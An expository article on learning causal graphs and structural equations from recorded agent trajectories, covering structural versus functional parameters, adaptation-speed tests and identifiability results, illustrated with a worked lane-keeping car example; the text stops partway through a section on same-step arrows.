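# Causal discovery from observational trajectories: learning causal graphs and structural equations from agent behaviour data

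## Causal graphs, structural equations and recorded trajectories

Causal discovery is the attempt to infer from data which variables cause which. Researchers have long used it to study systems they cannot freely experiment on, such as brains and climates. More recently, they have applied it to records of behaviour, such as a car's positions and steering movements, or a physician's successive prescriptions and the patient's condition after each. A trajectory is a record that lists, in order, the states an agent encountered and the actions it took.

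The field uses two ideas of causation. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's modern form to the economist Clive Granger, for whom one time series causes another if its past helps to predict the other's future. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later defined causation in terms of intervention, so that X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y, whether or not anyone can make the change. Acting means changing things from outside, so people who study agents mostly want Pearl's definition, even where their tools derive from Granger's.

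### Structural equations and the graphs they imply

Pearl's account starts from equations. A structural equation is a rule that produces the value of one variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for every influence from outside the model. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

v ← f(pa, u)

where pa are the direct causes of v (its "parents") and u is the noise. The arrow takes the place of an equals sign because the rule runs one way only. Anyone can solve Y = 2X + noise for X, and a person who sees a high Y may sensibly infer a high X, but pushing Y up does nothing to X. A structural causal model is a set of such equations, one for each variable, together with a probability distribution for the noise.

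*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes how to derive the causal graph from the equations. Each variable becomes a node, and each equation adds an arrow from every variable on its right-hand side to the variable on its left.

A causal graph holds much less information than the structural equations behind it. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, treatment at a clinic affects recovery, and reversing the sign of that effect, so that the better treatment becomes the worse one, leaves the graph unchanged. An arrow means only that an influence is possible, while a missing arrow rules one out. Learning which arrows exist and learning the equations are therefore separate tasks, and many algorithms keep separate parameters for each.

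An intervention replaces one structural equation and leaves the others unchanged. The simplest kind, written do(X = x), sets X to a fixed value x and deletes every arrow into X from the graph. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives the example of a fire that makes smoke, which sets off an alarm. Someone who hears the alarm should think a fire more likely. But if someone sets it off with the test button, this cuts the arrow from smoke to alarm, and the ringing is no longer evidence of a fire. In symbols, P(fire | alarm) is higher than P(fire), while P(fire | do(alarm)) equals P(fire).

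Prediction and intervention can come apart even in a system with no randomness at all. Butler and colleagues describe two series, X and Y, that follow these rules:

X(t) = 3.9 X(t−1) (1 − X(t−1))

Y(t) = 3.7 Y(t−1) (1 − Y(t−1) − 0.2 X(t−1))

X affects Y, but Y does not affect X. Two successive values of Y still determine the current value of X exactly, because one can solve the second equation for X(t−1) and then use the first to compute X(t). Treating predictive power as causation could therefore lead someone to draw an incorrect arrow from Y to X.

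### Chains, forks and colliders

Any larger graph breaks down into patterns of three variables, and these determine which variables move together in the data.

In the causal chain fire → smoke → alarm, fires and ringing alarms are correlated. But once we know how much smoke there is, knowing whether there was a fire doesn't help predict whether the alarm rings, so the middle variable, smoke, screens off fire from the alarm.

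In a fork, one cause has two effects. Jogging, for example, improves fitness and reduces weight. Fitness and weight loss are therefore associated, but the association should vanish among people who jog the same amount. Ambuehl and colleagues, who use this example, point out that some of the association would probably remain in practice, because cycling has the same two effects. If nobody recorded the cycling, it is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences two or more of the recorded ones.

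A collider is a variable with two causes, and holding it fixed has the opposite effect, in that it can create an association between causes that were unrelated. Suppose a university admits students either for their ability or because their parents gave money, and suppose ability and parental wealth are unrelated in the population. Among admitted students, learning that a student has rich parents lowers one's estimate of the student's ability, since a donation may be enough to explain the admission.

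The causal Markov condition generalises what happens in the chain and the fork. Given the values of its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything except its own direct and indirect effects. For the fire alarm this means that the joint probability splits into a product with one factor per variable:

P(fire, smoke, alarm) = P(fire) × P(smoke | fire) × P(alarm | smoke)

The condition holds whenever the noise terms are independent of one another, according to *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (2020). Hidden confounders can break that independence, so many methods assume there are none, an assumption called causal sufficiency.

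Under the Markov condition, a causal graph implies certain independences in the data. Inferring the graph from the data requires a further assumption, faithfulness, that every independence in the data follows from the graph. Every causal link must therefore produce a statistical dependence, and two influences that exactly cancel would violate the assumption. Even under both assumptions, several graphs may fit the data. The chain and the fork, for example, both imply only that the two outer variables are independent given the middle one, so they belong to the same Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same independences.

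### From a trajectory to a graph

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from rewards, usually describes an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the earlier history provides no further information about the next state. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, the state is a shop's stock on a given day, the action is the manager's decision whether to reorder, and the reward is the day's profit.

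A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses its actions, and the behaviour policy is the one the agent followed during the recording. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, write a trajectory as the sequence (s0, a0, s1, a1, …). A transition is one step of a trajectory, consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

Nothing in this description refers to causes inside the state, which it treats as a single lump. To get a causal graph, one splits the state into its component variables (position, speed, the reading on an instrument) and writes a structural equation for each. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, put the whole process in this form:

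- action: A(t) = f_A(S(t), U(t))
- reward: R(t) = f_R(S(t), A(t), U(t))
- next state: S(t+1) = f_S(S(t), A(t), U(t))

U(t) contains the unrecorded influences. If part of U(t) affects both an action and its outcome, it is a hidden confounder, and observing an agent take the action is no longer equivalent to making the agent take it.

The policy is one more structural equation here. The environment's equations determine the reward and the next state, and the agent's equation determines the action. Switching to a different agent is therefore an intervention in the exact sense above, since it replaces the equation for the action and leaves the others unchanged. Data are observational when the learner sets no variables itself and only observes what happens under the behaviour policy.

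Agent behaviour also involves feedback. A driver's steering changes the car's position, and the position changes the steering. A causal graph in Pearl's sense may not contain such a cycle, so the standard solution is to unroll the loop over time, giving each variable a separate node at every step. Position at one step then affects steering at the same step, which affects position at the next. Butler and colleagues distinguish three ways to draw the result. The full graph has a node for every variable at every recorded time, and becomes unmanageable for all but short series. A window graph covers only as many steps as the slowest direct influence takes to act. A summary graph omits time, has one node per variable and may contain cycles.

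The window graph is enough only if the same arrows and the same rules hold at every step, a property Butler and colleagues call causal stationarity. The data themselves can still be unsteady. A random walk, in which each value is the last one plus fresh noise, spreads out without limit but is causally stationary because its rule never changes. Much of what makes trajectories useful depends on this property, because it means that a thousand recorded transitions are a thousand instances of the same mechanisms, when otherwise each might be the only instance of its kind.

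### A car that keeps to its lane

A small invented example can carry most of the ideas that matter for agents. A car travels along a lane. Its distance from the lane centre at step t is x(t), positive to the right, and the driver's steering is a(t). A slow instrument on the dashboard, w(t), displays a smoothed version of the distance. The equations are

- x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + 0.5 a(t) + u(t)
- a(t) = −x(t) + e(t)
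- w(t+1) = 0.5 w(t) + 0.5 x(t) + v(t)

where u, e and v are noise terms, independent of one another and from step to step. The state is the pair (x, w). The second equation is the behaviour policy: the driver steers against the displacement, with some unsteadiness e. With all the noise at zero and a start one unit to the right of centre, the trajectory begins like this:

| Step | Distance x | Dashboard w | Steering a |
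|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −1.000 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.500 | −0.400 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.450 | −0.160 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.305 | −0.064 |

In the window graph, the distance x(t) has arrows to the steering a(t), the next distance x(t+1) and the next dashboard reading w(t+1). The steering's only arrow goes to x(t+1). The dashboard reading's only arrow goes to its own next value, so it affects neither the car nor the driver. In the summary graph, distance and steering have arrows to each other, distance has an arrow to the dashboard reading, and distance and the dashboard reading each have an arrow to themselves.

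### Three things one might want to recover

Someone who holds a large number of such trajectories, and does not know the equations, could be after quite different things.

The environment's graph is made up of the arrows into the next state, which here consists of x(t+1) and w(t+1). It describes how the car and its instrument work, and it stays the same whoever is driving.

The arrows into a(t) make up the graph of what drives the agent's actions. In the lane example, only the distance should have such an arrow, although the dashboard reading changes with the distance and could be mistaken for a cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a neural network that learns to drive by copying a human from camera images. The images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is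 on, which fits the recordings very well but fails on the road, because the light is an effect of braking.

The causal model an agent relies on consists of its beliefs about what its actions will do, and those may be false. Ambuehl and colleagues mention a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have happened anyway. The spending makes sense only if the firm's model has an arrow from advertising to sales, whether or not advertising actually increases sales. A sufficiently adaptable agent's beliefs should be close to the truth. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which keeps performing well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of the parts relevant to its goal. Their proof covers only tasks in which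 the agent's decision does not alter the environment, which excludes driving a car.

Most work on trajectories tries to learn the environment's causal graph, usually to plan with it. A model that predicts the next state well can still fail at planning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains why, using the example of windscreen wipers. A car's speed depends on the accelerator and the brake, not the wipers. But in recordings made only on rainy days, wiper use and slowing down are correlated, because rain causes both. A model that takes every variable as input will still predict deceleration when someone turns on the wipers in dry weather to clean the glass.

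More recordings of the same kind do not cure this, and for linear models the reason takes one line of algebra. Suppose the loss of speed is βB, where B is the braking, and in the recordings the wiper setting W stays very close to γB. Then the predictor

(β − λγ)B + λW

fits the recordings about equally well for any value of λ, because the two terms in λ nearly cancel. The data leave open how much credit goes to the wipers. Zhu and colleagues worked out what happens under the usual remedy, a penalty on large weights, in the simplest case of one true cause and one false one. The penalty settles on a λ between −1/2 and 1/2, generally not zero, and further from zero the more tightly W and B move together in the recordings. Their upper bound on the model's error under other conditions then rises by an amount proportional to |λ|(|γ| + 1) for each false cause the model includes.

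A model can also predict without error and still be a bad guide to action. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a rooster that crows only before sunrise. Its crowing predicts the sunrise perfectly, but an agent that planned with a causal graph that had an arrow from crowing to sunrise would try to bring on a sunny day by forcing the rooster to crow.

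## Structural parameters and functional parameters

*Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions* (Ke, Bilaniuk et al., 2019) uses two sets of parameters to learn the causal graph and structural equations of a system with M variables.

The structural parameters, written γ (gamma), are an M × M matrix of real numbers. The entry γ_ij encodes the learner's belief that variable j is a direct cause of variable i:

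P(j → i) = σ(γ_ij) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_ij))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A γ of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a γ of 4 gives 0.98, and a γ of −4 gives 0.02.

The functional parameters, written θ (theta), include one set θ_i for each variable i, which determines the probability distribution of i given its direct causes. In Ke and colleagues' method, θ_i holds the weights of a small neural network that could take any of the other variables as input. The learner tosses a biased coin for every possible arrow, setting c_ij to 1 if the arrow from j to i is present and 0 if not. It then multiplies each input to network i by its c_ij, which sets to zero every variable that is not a direct cause of i in that graph.

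For the car in its lane, suppose that influences take one step to act, except that the driver responds to the current state. Eight arrows are then possible. The rules are linear, so θ_ij can be a plain coefficient, and the equation for the next distance is

x(t+1) = c_xx θ_xx x(t) + c_xw θ_xw w(t) + c_xa θ_xa a(t) + noise

A learner that had recovered the whole system might hold these values:

| Effect | Distance x(t) | Dashboard w(t) | Steering a(t) |
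|---|---|---|---|
| Next distance x(t+1) | γ = 4, θ = 0.9 | γ = −4, θ = anything | γ = 4, θ = 0.5 |
| Steering a(t) | γ = 4, θ = −1 | γ = −4, θ = anything | not possible |
| Next dashboard w(t+1) | γ = 4, θ = 0.5 | γ = 4, θ = 0.5 | γ = −4, θ = anything |

θ also includes the sizes of the three noise terms. Where γ is −4, the coin almost always comes up 0, so the coefficient hardly ever matters. Ke and colleagues treat learning as finished once every probability is close to 0 or 1, and they read off the graph by keeping the arrows above 0.5.

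### Reasons to keep them apart

An arrow either exists or does not, while a coefficient can take any value. Eight possible arrows make 2⁸ = 256 graphs, and the number grows rapidly as variables are added. Ke and colleagues estimate that keeping a separate model for every graph over M variables would take on the order of 2^(M²) models. The matrix γ needs only M² numbers, and because σ(γ) varies smoothly, a learner can gradually adjust the probability it assigns to an arrow.

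The structural and functional parameters depend on each other even when they are kept separate. Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* that a mechanism can't be defined without the graph, because the graph determines its inputs. In the lane example, suppose the learner is certain of every arrow into x(t+1) except the one from steering, for which γ = 0. Half the graphs it draws include steering, and their best coefficients are 0.9 for distance and 0.5 for steering. The other half leave steering out. The driver steers against the displacement, so distance then has to account for the steering too, and its best coefficient is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The same θ has to serve both kinds of graph. If the distance and the driver's unsteadiness e have the same variance, the least-squares compromise is 0.57 for distance and 0.33 for steering, which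 is not the best fit for either kind of graph. Because each set of parameters affects the best value of the other, Ke and colleagues train them in turns.

The graph can also be right while the mechanisms are wrong. As with the clinic's treatment, reversing the sign of the steering coefficient leaves every arrow in place, but a planner using the model would steer the car off the road. An extra arrow from the dashboard to the next distance, with a coefficient of 0.001, makes the graph wrong but barely changes predictions. *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) therefore scores the graph and the mechanisms separately. It scores the graph by the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to reach the true graph (the structural Hamming distance), and the mechanisms by the squared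 error in θ.

### Mechanisms as reusable parts

*A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (Heckerman, 2013), a paper that dates from 1995, discusses parameter modularity, an assumption that lets a mechanism carry over from one graph to another. If a variable has the same direct causes in two candidate graphs, prior beliefs about its parameters should be the same in both. In the lane example, the learner's beliefs about the effect of steering on distance should not depend on whether the driver looks at the dashboard. This saves a great deal of work, because the 256 graphs have three mechanisms each, or 768 in total, but only 8 + 4 + 8 = 20 different combinations of an effect with a set of causes.

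Heckerman's justification is that if the same variables cause x in two possible worlds, it is reasonable to expect the same mechanism in both. His rule for experimental data follows the same logic: when someone sets a variable from outside, that observation should not change the parameters of the variable's own mechanism. For example, if a passenger grabs the wheel, the recording is evidence about how the car responds but not about how the driver steers.

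Mechanisms are not always independent, however. In Heckerman's example, a circuit has two buffers in series, and overheating can make both fail at once. Adding temperature to the model makes the two mechanisms independent again, though this helps less if the data don't include temperature.

Modularity is most useful when the data distribution changes. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) describes the "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis that such changes usually come from changes in a few mechanisms. If this holds, a model whose parts match the causal mechanisms needs to update only those few, while a model that factorizes the same distribution non-causally may need retraining throughout. For example, if a new driver takes over the car, only the row for a(t) needs to change.

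Economists use "structural parameter" differently, to mean a quantity that stays fixed when policy changes, such as a household's patience or a firm's technology. Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of forecasting models made this idea central to economics. The lane's 0.9 and 0.5 are structural in this sense because they do not depend on who is driving. The coefficient of 0.4, obtained by predicting the next distance from the present distance alone, is not structural, because it would be 0.65 with a gentler driver who steers by −0.5x(t). Most of what economists call structural parameters would therefore belong in θ here, not in γ.

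### Does the right graph adapt faster?

If the right graph lets a learner update one mechanism and keep the rest, the speed of updating might reveal which graph is right. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) tested this with two variables, A and B, each with ten possible values, where A causes B. One model stored P(A) and P(B | A), and the other stored P(B) and P(A | B). The two models fit equally well after training on plenty of data from one setting. The researchers then changed P(A) at random, left P(B | A) alone, and let both models adjust to new examples one at a time.

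Bengio and colleagues ran this experiment 10,000 times, with 100 starting distributions and 100 changes to each. The causal model typically adapted faster. Its lead was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and the other model eventually caught up. They attribute the lead to the number of parameters each model has to change. If each variable has N possible values, the causal model has to re-estimate only P(A), which has N − 1 free parameters, or 9 here. In the other model, Bayes' rule makes both P(B) and P(A | B) depend on P(A), so all N² − 1 = 99 parameters have to change.

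They then used the speed difference to train γ, which in this experiment is a single number: σ(γ) is the belief that A causes B, and 1 − σ(γ) the belief that B causes A. (Ke and colleagues' matrix has a separate entry for each direction, so both arrows can be absent.) After each short bout of adaptation, the gradient of the loss is

σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ)

where Δ measures how much better the A → B model predicted the new examples while adapting, as a difference in log-likelihood. Starting from γ = 0, a Δ of 2 gives a gradient of −0.38, and a step of that size raises the belief from 0.50 to 0.59. In their runs it converged to 1 within 500 bouts.

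The experiment changed only the cause, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that changing P(B | A) would give a smaller advantage. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that the advantage can reverse. They first objected to the counting argument, because guarantees for this kind of training typically depend on how far the parameters have to move, not how many have to move. They measured this as the squared distance between the old parameters and the best new ones. When the cause changes, that distance is at least K times greater for the wrong model, where K is the number of possible values. But when an intervention sets the effect without regard to the cause, the distance can be shorter for the wrong model.

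Their simulations with K = 20 confirmed this. With starting distributions like those Bengio and colleagues had used, the wrong model adapted faster after a change to the effect. Counting parameters would have predicted a slight advantage for the causal model, which had 380 numbers to update, against 399 for the wrong model. The causal model was still faster on average over an equal mix of changes to cause and effect. But those starting distributions contain a clue to the causal direction even before anything changes. When Le Priol and colleagues removed the clue, the causal model had only a slight lead after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent lead after changes to the effect.

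In behaviour data, replacing the driver changes the steering mechanism. Steering is a cause of the next distance, so the change favours the model with the correct direction for that arrow. But steering is also an effect of the present distance, and for that arrow the model that adapts faster may have the wrong direction. It also helps to know which mechanism changed. For linear models with additive shifts, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) derives strong guarantees of fast adaptation when the learner knows both the graph and which variables shifted, and weaker guarantees when either is unknown.

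### Cases that strain the distinction

Suppose γ makes the arrow from the dashboard to the next distance almost certain, but its θ is exactly 0. The model then makes the same predictions as it would without the arrow, even for interventions, so no experiment on these variables could show whether the arrow exists. Researchers decide by convention, usually causal minimality, which excludes arrows the model doesn't need. In practice, they enforce it with a penalty on the number of arrows. *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (2026) reports that without such a penalty, its method chose graphs with too many arrows, which matched the test data closely but were worse at identifying the true arrows. The penalty can also delete real arrows with weak effects. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every real effect is large compared with the noise, and in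 their simulations no coefficient is smaller than 0.5 in absolute value.

In linear models, one matrix can hold both the graph and the mechanisms. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) models each variable as a weighted sum of others plus noise, and stores the weights in a single matrix. Its non-zero positions give the graph and their values give the mechanisms. For the lane, the matrix would contain the θ values from the table, with 0 in place of "anything". A separate γ is still useful because estimates from noisy data are almost never exactly zero, and an estimate of 0.03 could mean a weak arrow or none. The paper therefore also calculates the probability that each arrow exists given the data, which is what σ(γ) is for. A neural network has no single weight per arrow to test against zero. In a simulation in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure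 and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023), the mechanisms of 20 variables needed 2,220 parameters, although there were only 380 possible arrows.

An arrow whose probability stays at 0.5 is one the learner is undecided about, not one with half the normal effect. Even so, a matrix of separate probabilities can misrepresent what the learner knows. Suppose the data show that A and B are directly linked but not which way the arrow points. Then exactly one of A → B and B → A is right, and each has probability 0.5. If the learner samples each arrow independently, a quarter of its graphs will have no arrow and another quarter will have both, which is a cycle, so half its graphs will be ones it has already ruled out. *SVI-DAG* (Zinage, 2026) instead learns a joint distribution over the whole γ matrix, so the probability of one arrow can depend on another. It also samples an order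 for the variables and allows arrows to run only one way along it, which rules out cycles.

### Joint posteriors over graph and mechanisms

A Bayesian learner can express its uncertainty about the graph G and the mechanisms θ in one distribution, given the data D:

P(G, θ | D) ∝ P(D | G, θ) P(θ | G) P(G)

*Moment Matters* (2026) describes the older practice as averaging over all possible values of θ and keeping only P(G | D). Deleu and colleagues note that this average has an efficient exact formula only for limited classes of model, such as linear models with Gaussian noise. Keeping θ in the distribution avoids computing this average and allows the mechanisms to be neural networks. It also lets researchers study causal effects, not only the graph's arrows. For example, *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) samples pairs of graphs and weights in which one variable's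 total effect on another exceeds a chosen threshold.

Deleu and colleagues sample from the joint distribution with a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model that builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given score. Here the score is the right-hand side of the formula above. The network starts with no arrows, adds them one at a time without creating a cycle, and determines when to stop. It draws θ only after the graph is complete, so the number of mechanism parameters can depend on the graph.

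Five variables allow few enough graphs to list them all and calculate the exact probability of each arrow. Over 20 datasets of 100 observations each, the arrow probabilities from Deleu and colleagues' method had a correlation of 0.998 with the exact ones, compared with 0.819 for the next best method. The method did worse on larger problems. On 4,200 measurements of 11 proteins, it underestimated the probability of the graphs and mechanisms it sampled, and its samples clustered on a few graphs.

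Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues also build graphs with a GFlowNet, but they use a single distribution over the coefficients for all graphs and mask out the coefficients that a given graph doesn't use. This leads to the same sort of compromise as the 0.57 and 0.33 in the lane example, and they suspect it biases their results. Their method still did better than Deleu and colleagues' on simulated systems of 20 and 50 variables, although Deleu and colleagues had reported the best predictions of any method they tried on linear systems of 20 variables. The two tests used different coefficients. Deleu and colleagues drew theirs from a standard normal distribution, which puts about 38% of them within 0.5 of zero. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues excluded that range, and they speculate that the larger coefficients made training unstable for Deleu and colleagues' method.

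## What passive trajectories can identify

The arrow probabilities σ(γ) can settle near 0 or 1 only if the data can distinguish a graph that has the arrow from one that lacks it. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, call a causal graph identifiable if no structural equations with a different graph could generate the same probability distribution. This definition assumes unlimited data, so if a graph is not identifiable, more recordings of the same kind will not identify it.

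### Data without time order

Independence tests cannot distinguish the graphs in a Markov equivalence class, because those graphs all imply the same independences. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1991 that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a collider whose two causes are not directly linked.

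Suppose someone strips the time stamps from the recordings of the car in its lane and keeps three numbers from each transition: the distance x, the steering a and the next dashboard reading w′. To keep other influences out, suppose too that every transition began with the same dashboard reading. Steering and w′ are correlated, because both respond to the distance, and they become independent once the distance is fixed. Three graphs imply this pattern:

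- a ← x → w′
- a → x → w′
- a ← x ← w′

Only the top graph is true. In the middle one, steering causes the distance that the driver was actually reacting to, and in the bottom one, the instrument moves the car. The remaining arrangement, a → x ← w′, is a v-structure, and it implies the opposite pattern, in which a and w′ are unrelated until we condition on x. The data therefore rule out the v-structure but cannot separate the other three graphs. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes the usual diagram for such a class, which keeps the arrowheads that all its graphs share and draws every other link as a plain line. Here that gives a — x — w′. If the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, the three graphs also fit any dataset equally well, so comparing their fit cannot separate them either.

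### What time order adds

An effect cannot precede its cause. The reading w′ comes one step after the distance, which rules out the bottom graph, and the driver sees the distance before steering, which rules out the middle one.

The same reasoning works for larger systems. *Orientability of Causal Relations in Time Series using Summary Causal Graphs* (2025) notes that if no variable influences another within a single step, every arrow points forward in time. By Verma and Pearl's criterion, equivalent graphs must link the same pairs, so once the directions are fixed, each equivalence class contains only one graph. The 256 candidate graphs for the lane therefore all imply different sets of independences, and the remaining task is to find out which links exist.

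### A theorem with five assumptions

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, proved that one independence test per possible arrow can be enough. They assume that:

- the causal Markov condition and faithfulness hold;
- the learner observes the full state, and the present state and action contain everything about the past that matters for the future;
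- every state variable affects its own next value (a self-link);
- no variable affects another within the same step, or at an earlier one;
- given the present state and action, the next values of the state variables are independent of one another.

Let s_i(t) be a variable of the present state and s_j(t+1) a variable of the next state. The theorem is that s_i(t) is a direct cause of s_j(t+1) if the two are still dependent after conditioning on the action and all the other present state variables. Similarly, the action is a direct cause of s_j(t+1) if the two are still dependent after conditioning on the whole present state.

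The lane example needs six tests, because the distance, the dashboard reading and the steering could each affect both the next distance and the next reading. General-purpose methods, which do not use the order of events, may have to repeat the test for each pair with many different sets of variables held fixed.

Wang and colleagues concede that two of the assumptions can fail in ordinary cases. Same-step links appear when the state contains redundant information, such as a robot arm's joint angles together with the position of its hand. The next values may not be independent when the observations are images.

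### Why the theorem holds

The proof depends on which paths carry dependence. A path is any unbroken sequence of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable along the path blocks it, unless that variable is a collider, meaning that both of its neighbouring arrows on the path point into it. A collider blocks the path unless we condition on it or one of its effects. Under the Markov condition, two variables are independent given the variables we condition on if every path between them is blocked.

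Take the dashboard reading w(t) and the next distance x(t+1), which have no arrow between them, and fix x(t) and a(t). One path runs back through the past:

w(t) ← x(t−1) → x(t) → x(t+1)

Fixing x(t) blocks it. Another runs through the future:

w(t) → w(t+1) → w(t+2) ← x(t+1)

Here w(t+2) is a collider, and nobody has fixed it or anything after it, so this path carries no dependence either.

Every other path between w(t) and x(t+1) is blocked. If the path ends with an arrow into x(t+1), it passes through another direct cause of x(t+1). All direct causes belong to step t, so the test has fixed this one, and it is not a collider on the path because its arrow points to x(t+1). If the path ends with an arrow out of x(t+1), it goes into the future and must turn back to reach w(t). The point where it turns back is a collider that the test leaves free, which blocks the path. Any dependence the test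 finds must therefore come from an arrow from w(t) to x(t+1).

This argument uses the Markov condition and the assumptions that imply that every direct cause is a recorded variable from the previous step. It doesn't use faithfulness or the fifth assumption, which mainly lets a learner predict each state variable separately and multiply the probabilities.

The self-links matter when one asks whether a hidden variable Q could affect both s_i(t) and s_j(t+1) and so imitate an arrow. If it did, there would be a path

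s_i(t−1) → s_i(t) ← Q → s_j(t+1)

Conditioning on the present state unblocks the collider s_i(t), so the past would help predict the future even when the present state is known, contradicting the second assumption. This step needs faithfulness, because an unblocked path guarantees dependence only if nothing cancels it.

For the action, Wang and colleagues argue more briefly that it has no causes, so nothing can influence both the action and the next state. That is true of random actions but not of a driver who steers against the displacement. The conclusion still holds if the driver responds only to the recorded state, because conditioning on that state blocks a(t) ← x(t) → x(t+1). It can fail if an unrecorded variable affects both the steering and the next distance, and the action has no self-link that would reveal such a variable. Checking that the present state screens off the past doesn't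 help either, because Bareinboim and colleagues show that this Markov property can hold both in passively recorded data and in data from an imposed policy.

### From an arrow to a dependence

To conclude that an arrow is absent, a learner needs the converse, that every real arrow produces a dependence the test can find. Faithfulness is the usual guarantee, and it fails when influences cancel, as they do in the lane if the driver steers by −1.8x(t) + e(t):

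x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.5(−1.8x(t) + e(t)) + u(t) = 0.5e(t) + u(t)

The present distance and the next are now uncorrelated, although the first causes the second. Wang and colleagues' test still finds the arrow because it fixes the steering, and among moments with the same steering, a larger present distance leads to a larger next distance. The test therefore needs only causal minimality, not full faithfulness, provided that every combination of values can occur. Peters and colleagues prove that minimality is equivalent to each effect still depending on each of its direct causes when the other direct causes are fixed.

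The coverage proviso fails if the driver never wavers, so that e(t) is always zero and a(t) = −x(t) exactly. Conditioning on the present distance then leaves no variation in the steering, and conditioning on the steering leaves none in the distance. The test therefore finds no conditional dependence between either variable and the next distance, and it removes both real arrows even though each variable predicts the next distance well on its own.

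Slight wavering helps, but not by much. Conditional mutual information, the measure Wang and colleagues use, is the average improvement in the log-probability of the outcome from knowing one more variable. With Gaussian noise, its value for the steering arrow is

½ ln(1 + 0.25 σ_e² / σ_u²)

where σ_e and σ_u are the standard deviations of the driver's unsteadiness and of the noise in the car's movement. If the two are equal this gives 0.11. If the driver is ten times steadier it gives about 0.001, and a learner needs roughly a hundred times as many transitions to detect the arrow. Guarantees for finite data therefore assume more than faithfulness. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025), which studies how to recover a graph from the trajectories of networked agents, requires the conditional mutual information of every true arrow to exceed some fixed positive number. It also limits how many direct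 causes a variable may have.

### The 2025 proposition for causal Markov decision processes

Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025), in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, define a causal Markov decision process as an ordinary one with a causal graph for the next state and the reward. Their proposition has two parts:

1. A present state variable or action V has no arrow to a next-state variable or reward Y if V and Y are independent given the other direct causes of Y, under any policy.
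2. If no unobserved variable influences both V and Y, the trajectories identify all the arrows.

Caron and colleagues' test fixes only the true direct causes of Y, while Wang and colleagues' test fixes everything else in the present. Fixing fewer variables is easier on a small dataset, but the learner does not know the direct causes at the start, and searching for them adds steps that can go wrong. Caron and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes, whereas Wang and colleagues partly derive this from the self-links. Faithfulness appears only in the proof sketch.

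The phrase "under any policy" is ambiguous. If it means that independence under the policy that produced the data is enough to rule out an arrow, the unwavering driver is a counterexample. The claim is safer if it requires independence under every policy, but recordings of one driver cannot establish that. Caron and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by starting with data from a random policy.

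Their main example also goes beyond the proposition. An agent pulls a lever that moves a door, and a light shows whether the door is open:

X(t+1) = f_X(X(t), A(t)) + noise

Z(t+1) = f_Z(X(t+1)) + noise

X is the door and Z is the light. The arrow from X(t+1) to Z(t+1) connects two variables at the same time step, whereas the proposition covers only causes from the present state and action. A learner restricted to those causes will find an arrow from the lever to the light, since pulling the lever does change the light. The resulting graph gives correct predictions about pulling the lever but wrong ones about what happens if someone props the door open after the pull.

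The simulation they report depended on a different feature of the graph, the absence of an arrow from the light to the reward. An agent could expect to earn at most about 20 points an episode. When the light worked normally, two agents without a causal graph earned 18.6 each and the causal agent earned 19.1. With the light fixed at zero, the other two fell to 17.6 and 17.0, while the causal agent stayed at 19.1. When the researchers reversed the light's response to the door, the two agents without a graph earned only 9.6 and 1.3.

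### Arrows within a single step

Same-step arrows matter because recordings are often slower than the system they describe. Suppose the dashboard in the car responds at once, so that w(t+1) = 0.5w(t) + 0.5x(t+1). Substituting the equation for x(t+1) gives

w(t+1) = 0.5w(t) + 0.45x(t) + 0.25a(t) + 0.5u(t)

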